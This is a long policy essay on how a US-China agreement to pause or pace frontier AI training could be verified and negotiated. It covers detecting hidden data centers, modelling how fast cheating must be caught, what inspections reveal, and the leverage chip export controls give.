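The evidence for the 10,000-chip threshold is thin. It comes from one researcher's image classifier, which found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the threshold assumes that nobody is hiding data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten write that with deliberate concealment, nobody can rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

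Electricity records help in a similar way, because data centers draw nearly the same power day and night, unlike most offices and shops. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories also run continuously, and millions of ordinary businesses each use at least as much power as a site with 100 chips.

Satellites can thus reliably find sites about 600 times larger than the draft's 16-chip limit. To enforce that limit, inspectors would need sales records, informants and searches. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) suggest inspecting suspicious sites and asking the suppliers of other data center equipment what they have sold and to whom. They expect that a well-hidden site with strong security would still be hard to find with these methods.

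Whistleblowers could expose some of the sites that other methods miss. A secret data center needs builders, electricians and engineers, and any of them might talk if the agreement protected them. This method also works less well for smaller sites, which employ fewer people. But a country that hid a million chips in sites of 10,000 would need 100 sites, each with its own staff.

Combining detection methods helps if they fail for different reasons. Suppose satellites, suppliers and informants each have a 30% chance of exposing a project within a year. If the chances are independent, the project has only a 34% chance of escaping all three. They may not be independent in China, where a government that can silence informants can probably silence suppliers too.

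### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors have found a data center, they need to tell whether it is running existing models or training new ones. The surest method is to switch the chips off and keep checking that they stay off. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require this wherever inspectors couldn't get enough assurance in other ways. Switching the chips off is also the most wasteful method, because it stops hospitals and businesses from using them.

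Another option is in-person inspection. In AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, inspectors would work alongside the staff of AI labs and data centers, question employees and examine the hardware. They might also direct AI agents to search company records for possible violations. AI Frontiers argues that these measures would make an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide. That seems plausible for a run inside an inspected lab, but inspectors can't question employees at a lab they don't know exists.

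Automatic checks would allow more ordinary use with fewer inspectors. For example, an operator could declare each job, and inspectors could rerun a sample to see whether the results match. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes putting devices on every data cable into and out of a data center. The devices would record a hash, a short code that changes if the data changes, of everything that passes. An auditor could later demand the original data and have a separate, privacy-preserving facility check it. The aim is to stop anyone who secretly trained a model inside from sending it out through those cables without leaving evidence.

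Researchers disagree about how soon such systems could be ready. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the monitoring technology for Plan A is one to two years away. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, recently recommended grants to organizations developing it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) concludes, under deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions, that governments could verify rules for data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. It also finds that existing hardware would be enough to verify some other agreements.

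Neither estimate means that the equipment will exist in a few years regardless of what governments do. In August 2026, IFP was still urging the United States to set up a consortium to develop verification technology, provide hardware for testing it, and coordinate construction of a fully verifiable data center.

| Task | Readiness | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Find large data centers that nobody is hiding | Works now | Little |
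| Track new chips | Technically feasible now | Time to agree on access to factories |
| Put human inspectors in known labs | Feasible now | Time to agree on access and train inspectors |
| Monitor chip use automatically | In development | One to two years, or "a few" |
| Find small or well-hidden sites | Unreliable | Unknown |
| Detect secret software research | Mostly proposals | Unknown |

Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. In their introduction to an interview about Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that each new data center would cost perhaps 0.1% to 1% more.

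The two countries could begin developing the equipment before agreeing on any limits. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points to the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. In a similar experiment with AI, each country could hide a few training jobs in a test data center and see whether the other's inspectors found them.

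### How large could a hidden project be?

Koopmanschap and Barten leave around a million chips unaccounted for, about 5% of the world total, and treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is probably far too high for China alone, because the missing chips have many owners in many countries, and most of those owners aren't hiding anything.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This is good evidence that large numbers of chips can get past officials, but it doesn't show that China could run them all in secret for years. The smugglers were evading American export controls, not treaty inspectors, and many of the chips may now be in ordinary data centers that Beijing would declare under an agreement.

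The AI Futures Project has tried to estimate how large a hidden Chinese project could be. It assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before an agreement, that both sides are competent, and that the United States never gets unambiguous evidence of a violation. Under these assumptions, it estimates that China would secretly have between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power when the agreement begins, with a middle estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Alexander uses 1.5% and reports that a hidden project of that size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

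A small share of a much larger future total is still a lot of chips. If 1.5 million H100-equivalents each performed 10¹⁵ operations a second, they would perform nearly 5 × 10²⁸ in a year, or almost 50,000 times the draft's limit for a single training run. The decade therefore depends on the project's view that a team with so few of the world's chips would make slow progress. It also depends on Plan A, which lets inspected companies keep improving their models for several years, so a hidden project would have to overtake models that were still getting better. Under a strict halt, those models would not improve, and the same hidden chips would be more dangerous.

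Starting early would help inspectors, because there would be fewer chips to find. Long public negotiations would make their job harder by giving both governments time to hide chips.

### The head start against the clock

A violation only gives China the lead if it overtakes America before America finds out and gets going again. Gan turns this into a simple test. America stays ahead if

detection time + restart time < catch-up time,

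where catch-up time is how long the secret program needs to match America's paused models.

In Gan's example, America is six months ahead, and a secret Chinese program would need 12 months to catch up. Gan takes both assumptions from the AI Futures Project. Catching up would take longer than six months because China makes much of its progress by copying American advances, and it would have less left to copy as it got closer to a paused America.

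Catch-up time also shrinks during the pause because both countries keep installing chips. The table applies Gan's catch-up times to a case where inspectors take six months to detect the program and American labs take one month to restart.

| Month of the pause in which cheating starts | Catch-up time (months) | Detection plus restart (months) | Time to spare (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 7 | 5.0 |
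| 12 | 8.6 | 7 | 1.6 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 7 | 0.1 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 7 | −1.3 |

With these numbers, inspectors who are fast enough on the first day are too slow after about a year and a half. A longer pause would need faster detection, a scheduled restart or limits on new chips. Gan assumes that installed computing power doubles every six months. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold chips is doubling every nine months. If that continued, inspectors would stay fast enough for longer.

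Even a restart in time would cost America part of its lead. Gan gives a simpler formula for research that proceeds at a steady speed:

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ.

Here δ is the share of the remaining gap that copying closes each month, and u is the ratio of China's progress from copying to its progress from its own research when America stops. A six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time imply that u is about 3.9 and δ is about 0.13. After seven months of undetected cheating, about a quarter of the original gap would remain.

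The size of the lead makes a big difference. If the lead were three months, as Raschka estimates for public models, and copying supplied the same share of China's progress, the catch-up time would be about six months, or less if copying supplied a smaller share. A seven-month response would then be too slow from the first day of the pause. This is the strongest argument a hawk can draw from the model, and someone who favors a pause should answer it with a plan for detecting cheating in much less than six months.

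In another respect, the example is too favorable to the cheater, because it assumes China could run its whole normal AI program in secret, when hidden chips would be only part of its total. In Gan's model, a program with a quarter of the computing power does its own research half as fast. The steady-speed formula then gives a catch-up time of about 16 months, or about 28 months with 1% of the computing power. Even these times may be too short, since the model assumes that a program with very few chips can copy American advances as easily as one with many.

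America could also make copying harder. In Gan's full model, halving the rate at which American methods reach China lengthens the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months.

The time inspectors take to find cheating varies. In Gan's model, monitoring that barely makes cheating unprofitable at the start of the pause would take 31 months on average to find a violation. For a 90% chance of detecting cheating within 12 months, the average would have to fall to about five months. At the monitoring cost Gan assumes, achieving this would cost more than three times what either country gains from the agreement. The most monitoring that both countries would be willing to pay for gives only about a 49% chance of detection within 12 months.

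Those results depend on a monitoring cost that Gan chose for illustration, and they would be very discouraging if it were realistic. At that cost, even the weaker monitoring uses up more than half of the gain from cooperating, which seems too high given that the hardware adds 1% or less to the price of a data center. Inspectors' salaries and secrets lost to the other side would add to the cost, so the true total is uncertain.

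Losing the lead for a while might not mean losing the race, either. In one version of the example, the secret program overtakes America's paused models while American labs wait out the full 36 months. America is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6, because its research is much faster. China would gain a lasting advantage only if it could use its temporary lead to do something decisive, such as disabling American data centers. Wagman (2026), who used to head Israel's authority against money laundering, says in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that perfect verification is impossible. Wagman proposes making cheating easy enough to detect, and harmful enough to the cheater, that complying is the better strategy.

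### Why software is harder to check than chips

Better AI comes from better algorithms as well as more chips, and inspectors can't count algorithms. A researcher can have an idea at home, test it on a few permitted chips and describe it in a short document. A data center running an approved model might also be used for forbidden research, if the model's task is to design its successor.

An idea may also have both permitted and forbidden uses. A method that lets a hospital run its chatbot on half as many chips might also let a lab train a stronger model on half as many. Scher and colleagues want their ban on dangerous research to be as narrow as possible, so inspectors would have to judge the purpose of each piece of research, which is much harder than counting chips.

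Better algorithms would also force inspectors to look for smaller sites, which are far more numerous. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. They conclude that finding hidden chips is the part of verification most likely to fail first as the required computing power falls.

Developers might also spread a training run over many separate places. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* acknowledges that the draft by the institute's own researchers didn't address this well enough because of how it defines the groups of chips that owners must register. Negotiators can improve the definition, but each such improvement brings more small computers under inspection.

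*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists and ranks 28 promising ways to check on research. Some would help expose secret projects, and others would monitor known organizations, check declared chips or keep dangerous knowledge from spreading. The ranking rests on an informal judgment of benefits and drawbacks, so the list is closer to a research agenda than to a tested system.

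The best evidence of secret research may come from people. Inspectors could interview leading scientists and notice when several of them stop publishing or change jobs without explanation. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing work on nuclear fission, guessed that the physicists were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. A halt in publishing would be a weaker clue today, because AI companies already keep much of their research private for commercial reasons, and weaker still if AI agents replaced most of the researchers.

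### What inspectors might learn

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. Inspectors who see enough to reassure their government may also learn how to copy a weapon, defeat it or destroy it. An agreement is possible only when some level of inspection can prove compliance without revealing too much. Gan cites this argument but leaves the lost secrets out of the model, which counts only the resources that monitoring uses. The model therefore makes agreements look easier in this respect than they are.

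The risk of exposing secrets depends on the verification method. A power meter reveals very little, and a count of chips only somewhat more. Rerunning a company's training job could expose its algorithms. The plan in AI Frontiers, in which inspectors and their AI agents search company records, might provide the most reassurance but would probably also reveal the most.

Military data centers are the hardest case. Exempting them would leave an obvious place to cheat, but neither army would want the other's inspectors near computers used to plan its operations. The two governments might settle for checks from outside the building, such as power measurements and hashes, and accept less certainty there.

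There is some interest in China in solving this problem. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong asks scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere to work out independent checks "without exposing model weights or trade secrets." The article addresses the difficulty that Coe and Vaynman describe, though it is one scholar's proposal and not an offer from the Chinese government.

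### Is China harder to watch than America?

In general, cheating could make an agreement one-sided, because it would be easier to detect in the United States than in China. American data centers appear in building permits, company reports and local newspapers, the kinds of public records Epoch AI uses to find them. An American engineer who discovered a secret training run could tell a reporter or a member of Congress, but a Chinese engineer who did so might go to prison, and a treaty's promise of protection would offer little reassurance.

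The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then secretly ran an enormous program to develop them. Western governments learned the program's true scale only when scientists defected around the end of the Cold War. The case shows that a government may sign a treaty while intending to break it, and that a closed society can keep the secret for well over a decade. Because the treaty had no inspections, the case leaves open whether inspectors would have caught the program.

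Dodge and Hochberg's worry that a treaty would bind only America therefore has some basis. But the difference in openness also gives America a reason to want inspections. China can already learn a good deal about American data centers from the internet, while America has fewer ways to find out what is in Chinese ones, so it would gain more from the right to visit them.

America could cheat as well. It kept the Manhattan Project secret from its own voters, but Soviet spies found out about it. America also has far more chips than China, so hiding the same percentage of them would allow a much larger secret project. Epoch AI couldn't link 4.5 million chips to a particular company. It attributes 1.12 million of these to China and the other 3.4 million to owners elsewhere.

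In the worked example, unequal compliance would leave only America restrained for seven months. America could withstand this if it had a six-month lead and the agreement was new. It could not with a three-month lead, or late in a long pause, unless China's hidden program was much smaller than its normal one.

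## Would China agree, and must the United States slow first?

Some American officials expect China to refuse to sign an agreement, which is a separate problem from whether it would cheat on one. On September 8, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at a public event, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If he is right that China won't pause, a mutual pause is impossible, so this is a real objection to one.

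But Bessent was making a prediction. He spoke before the two governments' AI talks that month, and Washington had not publicly proposed a pause to Beijing. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) gives his remark a hopeful reading, in which he might change his mind if China agreed to cooperate, and a gloomy one, in which he might still reject a pause.

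Another worry is that America would weaken itself just by seeking a deal, because it would slow down while China decided. That depends on whether America would have to slow down before China agreed.

### What Chinese leaders have said about limits

Chinese leaders talk readily about the dangers of AI. When Xi Jinping opened China's World AI Cooperation Organization, he said that countries should "ensure that AI is always under human control" and expressed some openness to international cooperation. But a government can support AI governance without agreeing to slow its own labs.

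It isn't clear what Xi wants to keep under control, either. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab points out that people in China define "loss of control" in many ways. An official who worries about a chatbot criticizing the Communist Party might use the same words as an engineer who worries about AI agents escaping from a lab.

The most detailed position came from the state broadcaster CCTV, in a post that many observers took to be China's conditions for the September talks. CCTV called for the talks to distinguish genuine security threats from mere technological competition, and for the United States to first prove that any rules would work equally well against its own companies. The Center for American Progress also quotes a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm.

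That proposal comes closer to joint limits than anything Xi said. It suggests that Beijing might discuss restricting particular abilities, such as breaking into power grids. A cap on all large training runs would be harder for Beijing to accept, because it would slow ordinary competition too. The word "possible" would let China stop at testing.

The second condition does require the United States to go first, but only in policing its own companies. CCTV suggested that Washington should investigate them and have outsiders audit them before asking China to restrict its models. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has mostly done this already. The government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI, and Illinois will require independent audits.

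This seems generous. The Illinois audits don't begin until 2028, the federal framework for testing models is secret, and nobody outside the federal government knows whether it is investigating OpenAI. Still, America could fully meet the condition without losing much of its lead, because an audit doesn't stop a training run.

### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and their governments agreed on several measures on AI, but none of them limits AI development.

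Chinese and American officials discussed AI during trade talks in September. China's Commerce Ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation process, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After the Washington summit that month, the governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a round due in November. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, interprets the emphasis on regular contact between officials as an attempt to make the relationship more durable.

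By mid-November, public statements still had not specified who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If a Chinese lab lost control of a group of AI agents, it would matter who answered the alert in Washington and what that person could do.

Bessent described a more ambitious dialogue on November 10. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This could help prepare for an agreement, since countries that test models in similar ways will more easily agree on which ones are dangerous. But it came without any commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

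The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Afterward Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he considered this one of the main achievements of the trip. In the official Chinese account, Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, but he doesn't mention military decisions (Xiong (2026), in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*).

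If Bessent's account is right, the two presidents broadened an earlier promise. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) reports that Xi and President Biden agreed in 2024 that a human, not an AI, must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon. Both promises concern how armed forces use AI, so a country could keep them while training new models as fast as its chips allowed.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on AI safety in Shenzhen. The article is weak evidence that the two sides went further, because neither Bessent's remarks nor the Chinese account mentions such an agreement. Those two sources also don't describe a separate November session of the AI dialogue.

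These agreements show that China will talk about AI safety and accept measures that require little sacrifice, but not whether China or the United States would accept a limit on training. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent said that American labs had to keep their lead.

### How a mutual plan looks from Beijing

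American critics of Amodei's pacing plan complain that it would hold the United States back while China caught up, but some critics in Beijing think it would preserve the American lead by slowing China down.

On September 16 the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, published *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026). The experts in the article argue that Amodei, who wants to slow down, and House Speaker Mike Johnson, who opposes a moratorium, both want to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, says that American companies got nervous as Chinese models improved. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," he says. Li Yong, a trade researcher, calls the talk of runaway AI an excuse for companies whose huge investments haven't given them an overwhelming lead.

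The American and Chinese critics can't both be right about the whole plan, but each is right about part of it. The limits among democracies would slow only American labs, while the export controls would slow only Chinese ones. Someone who reads about the export controls first could easily take Amodei's call for coordination with China as a request that China accept second place.

Ma also predicts that no company will really slow down. Anthropic's six-week delay, two months later, was small but is some evidence against him.

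China's better argument is the one Reagan made, that even an honest freeze favors whoever is ahead. It doesn't depend on Americans wanting to contain China.

Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, responded to the talk of a slowdown more vaguely than the experts in Qi's article, none of whom speaks for the government. He neither accepted nor rejected a joint slowdown. He called for open and inclusive AI development and said that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would hamper global governance.

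China may also distrust arms control for reasons unrelated to Amodei. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American columnist recalls telling someone in Beijing how long the United States and the Soviet Union took to build up nuclear coordination. "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," the person replied. This is one remark from an unnamed person, and the Soviet Union collapsed for many reasons besides its treaties. But if people close to Xi think the same way, American negotiators can't assume that their Chinese counterparts will see the Cold War treaties as a success.

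### When would America have to slow first?

An agreement would go through several stages, and the United States would not have to slow down before China in most of them.

| Stage | What happens | Must the US slow before China? |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | Washington proposes a limit, a starting date and inspections | No |
| Negotiation | Officials bargain over terms, and engineers try out ways to inspect | No |
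| Interim conduct | Labs decide what to do until the limits start | Only if Washington or the labs choose to |
| Entry into force | The limits start | No under a freeze; probably yes under a common ceiling |

If an American offer of restraint takes effect only when China accepts it, the United States doesn't have to slow down first. It doesn't have to slow down to negotiate either. In *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle*, MacCarthy suggests that the two countries could begin just by sharing information about AI risks and how to reduce them, without expecting an agreement at that stage.

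Talks can still do harm if they change what people do in the meantime. A company that expects a pause next year might put off building a data center, and China might drag out the talks to encourage such delays. But Washington could tell American companies to plan as if the talks will fail.

At the last stage, whether one country must stop before the other depends on the kind of limit they choose. Under a freeze, both stop on the same day, whatever level their models have reached. Under a common ceiling, each may continue until its models reach an agreed level, and the country in the lead gets there first. Suppose the ceiling is just above the best American models of December 2026. American labs would have to stop almost immediately, while Chinese labs could continue for about three months, by Raschka's estimate of the lead.

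Under a common ceiling, America would slow down before China. This still wouldn't be unilateral disarmament, because China would have to stop at the same level. But America would lose its lead, and a hawk could fairly object to that. Negotiators therefore face an awkward choice between a freeze, which would keep China in second place, and a common ceiling, which would let it catch up.

A gap could also open by accident. American labs might stop on the agreed day while inspectors took another month to confirm that Chinese labs had stopped. A treaty could avoid this by having inspectors visit the main data centers in both countries before either side switches anything off.

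### Racing, matching or moving first

Until the limits start, the United States could race while it negotiates, exchange small steps with China, or slow down first and hope that China follows. The cost of slowing alone is easy to estimate roughly. If American labs work at a fraction *s* of their normal speed for *t* months, and China carries on as before, America loses

(1 − *s*) × *t* months of its lead.

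The table applies this to a three-month lead, assuming that China never slows down.

| American policy | Speed (*s*) | Months (*t*) | Months lost | Lead left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race throughout the talks | 1 | 6 | 0 | 3 months |
| Stop for two weeks, then restart because China hasn't matched it | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 months |
| Slow by a quarter throughout the talks | 0.75 | 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 months |
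| Stop throughout the talks | 0 | 6 | 6 | 3 months behind |

The formula probably exaggerates the losses, since China would have less left to copy as it caught up. Even so, America could lose its lead by stopping for six months, while it would lose very little from a two-week trial that China ignored.

Racing while negotiating is the safest choice if the talks fail. It also gives China a reason to keep talking, since America would be extending or at least keeping its lead. The drawback is that after a year of talks, both countries would have much stronger models, and an accident might already have happened. Each would also have a reason to speed up just before the deadline, as the nuclear powers did when they hurried to finish their test series before the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests.

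Exchanging small steps, as Jervis suggests, limits the damage if one side backs out. The United States and China have already been working on a similar exchange in trade, with reciprocal tariff cuts covering about $30 billion of goods. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), the consultant George Chen suggests starting with something relatively easy, which can build trust. He was talking about farm goods and considers AI much harder, but the same approach could work for AI.

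The steps would have to be easy to check. For example, each country could switch off one known data center for the same two weeks, confirm that the other had done so by watching the site's power use fall, and then try two data centers. A promise to train models 10% more slowly would be almost useless, because nobody outside the lab could measure it. But this step-by-step method is slow. If dangerous models are six months away, governments can't spend a year building up to a pause.

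Some steps would be worth taking even if China did nothing in return, and they wouldn't require American labs to stop training. The Center for American Progress wants both countries to publish their research on keeping AI under control. If only America published it, Chinese developers could use it to make their models safer, which would be good for Americans too. Helen Toner, who runs a technology policy center at Georgetown University, thinks America could influence China a great deal by being honest about what it has observed, particularly in the attack on Hugging Face.

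Moving first is riskier, and it has had mixed results. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't. He announced talks in Moscow in the same speech, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a test ban less than two months later. In 1985 Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to join him. Reagan kept testing, and the Soviet Union started again in 1987.

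Kennedy had better timing, because the Soviet Union was ready for a deal. He also gave up little, since the United States had just finished a large series of nuclear tests. It would give up much more by stopping AI training while it held a three-month lead. Lifland's plan to pause first therefore needs either good evidence that China is ready for a deal or a short deadline for China to join.

### Could pressure bring China to sign?

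Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal.

The full title ends with "Trade Throttling for Pacing", which could mean that America should threaten to throttle trade, or that it should trade throttling away by promising not to hold China back if China agrees to pacing. The bargaining is much the same either way. China compares a deal with what it expects without one, so America can make the deal more attractive by making the alternative worse.

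Suppose Beijing scores an ordinary race at 50 and a deal that leaves it in second place at 45. It will refuse. If America can throttle China's trade or its access to chips, Beijing might score a race under those conditions at only 35. The deal is then better than the race, as long as Beijing believes the threat. Let *p* be the chance, in Beijing's view, that America would carry it out. China should sign if

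35*p* + 50(1 − *p*) < 45,

which means that *p* must be above one in three. These scores are only illustrative, but they show that a threat can work even if China thinks America is probably bluffing. They also show when it can't. If Beijing scored permanent second place at 20, it would prefer to race even if it was sure that America would carry out the threat.

A better offer would reduce the need for threats. If America promised to relax some chip controls after China signed, and this raised the deal's score to 48, *p* would have to be only about 13%. But the controls would have to depend on China's behavior, because Beijing would gain nothing from signing if America kept them either way. Amodei's plan has this problem because it asks China to cooperate without offering to lift the controls. An expiry date on the agreement might also help, because second place would no longer be permanent.

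The Center for American Progress puts less emphasis on pressure. It argues that the two countries don't need to trust each other, because each has its own reasons to fear losing control of AI. The Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and a rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten that. Wagman likewise thinks a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

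This kind of fear lowers the score Beijing would give a race. If Beijing thought a race was dangerous enough to score only 40, it would accept a deal worth 45 without any threat. So the two arguments are compatible, and pressure matters most if China isn't very worried.

But the Center also thinks Beijing is probably more afraid of an American lab than of a Chinese one, which it believes it can control. Such a government would certainly want America to slow down, but might see no reason to slow down itself. The CCTV post, which demanded that America deal with its own companies first, fits this attitude. American negotiators would need to persuade Beijing that Chinese labs could make the same mistakes, which shouldn't be impossible, since Chinese models are only a few months behind.

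Before the September summit, the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, doubted that Trump and Xi would slow down AI but did not rule it out (*Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI. Don't count them out either*, 2026). The results so far fit both parts of that view, because the two presidents have agreed to keep talking but have not agreed to slow down.

### How much leverage does America have?

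The United States has some leverage over China through chips, but it has already sold part of that leverage. In August 2025, the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume selling AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue (Bauerle Danzman, *A Strategy of Extraction*, 2026). By December it had approved sales of the more capable H200. It could have asked for inspections or a limit on training in exchange, although that would have seemed stranger in 2025 than it does now.

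Chip sales may also be worth less to China than they used to be. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips. He thought those companies were probably many years behind, which would make access to better American chips more valuable. But a government that wants to depend on its own factories might still turn the chips down.

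Relaxing the controls would also be risky, because China could hide some of the chips it bought. America might reduce this risk by selling chips only to data centers that admitted inspectors. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes a choice between using the controls in deals with China and enforcing them strictly, and predicts that a compromise is more likely than either. A compromise could be the worst basis for a pacing deal if it left China unsure what it would gain by signing or lose by refusing.

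Threats to restrict trade are harder to carry out, because China can retaliate. After the American tariffs of 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, minerals that many industries need, and Washington was still asking it to restore supplies in September 2026. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) argues that fear of disrupted trade was already changing American policy on chips. If Beijing believes this, it may put *p* well below one in three. The trade truce between the two countries expires on January 10, 2027, so both must soon decide how much disruption to accept.

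Pressure could also make an agreement less stable. A government that signed only to avoid punishment might break the deal as soon as it no longer needed American chips. An American threat would also seem to confirm the Global Times' view that pacing is a form of containment. The threat would look more like part of a mutual plan if America announced at the same time exactly what its own labs would give up.

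### What would count as a refusal?

Nobody can be confident that China would refuse until somebody has made a serious offer. That offer would have to be specific, because China can't refuse a limit that nobody has defined. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows what pacing means or how governments would implement it.

Suppose Washington proposed that both countries stop training runs above a certain size for one year, starting on the same day, with equal numbers of inspectors in each country. It would also have to explain what happens to chip controls during that year. The offer would need to come from officials who could commit the president. They should make it privately as well as publicly, since leaders sometimes reject in public what they are willing to discuss in private.

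If China said no, the negotiators would need to find out why. It might object to inspectors but accept checks from outside the buildings. It might reject a freeze but accept a common ceiling, or want the chip controls to end sooner. If China turned down several reasonable versions over a few months and made no counteroffer, that would be strong evidence that it wouldn't agree. A counteroffer that restrained only American labs would also count as a refusal.

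Silence, an article in the Global Times or a general statement from the Foreign Ministry would not be enough to show that China would refuse mutual restraint. Chinese rejection of a deal that capped China's AI training and kept every American export control in place would not be enough either, because China might have accepted a different deal.

Friendly Chinese statements about human control of AI shouldn't count as acceptance of mutual restraint. Better evidence would be a Chinese official agreeing to a specific limit on the size of training runs, or letting American inspectors into one large data center as a trial.

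By these standards, China has neither accepted a mutual slowdown nor refused one. A Reuters report quoted by the Center for American Progress says that before the September talks, the American side had floated the idea of asking AI labs in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks. That is much less than a joint limit on training. Since then, Trump has said that he would rather not combine efforts with China while America is ahead. Bessent may still be right that the Chinese won't pause, but the US government hasn't publicly asked them to.
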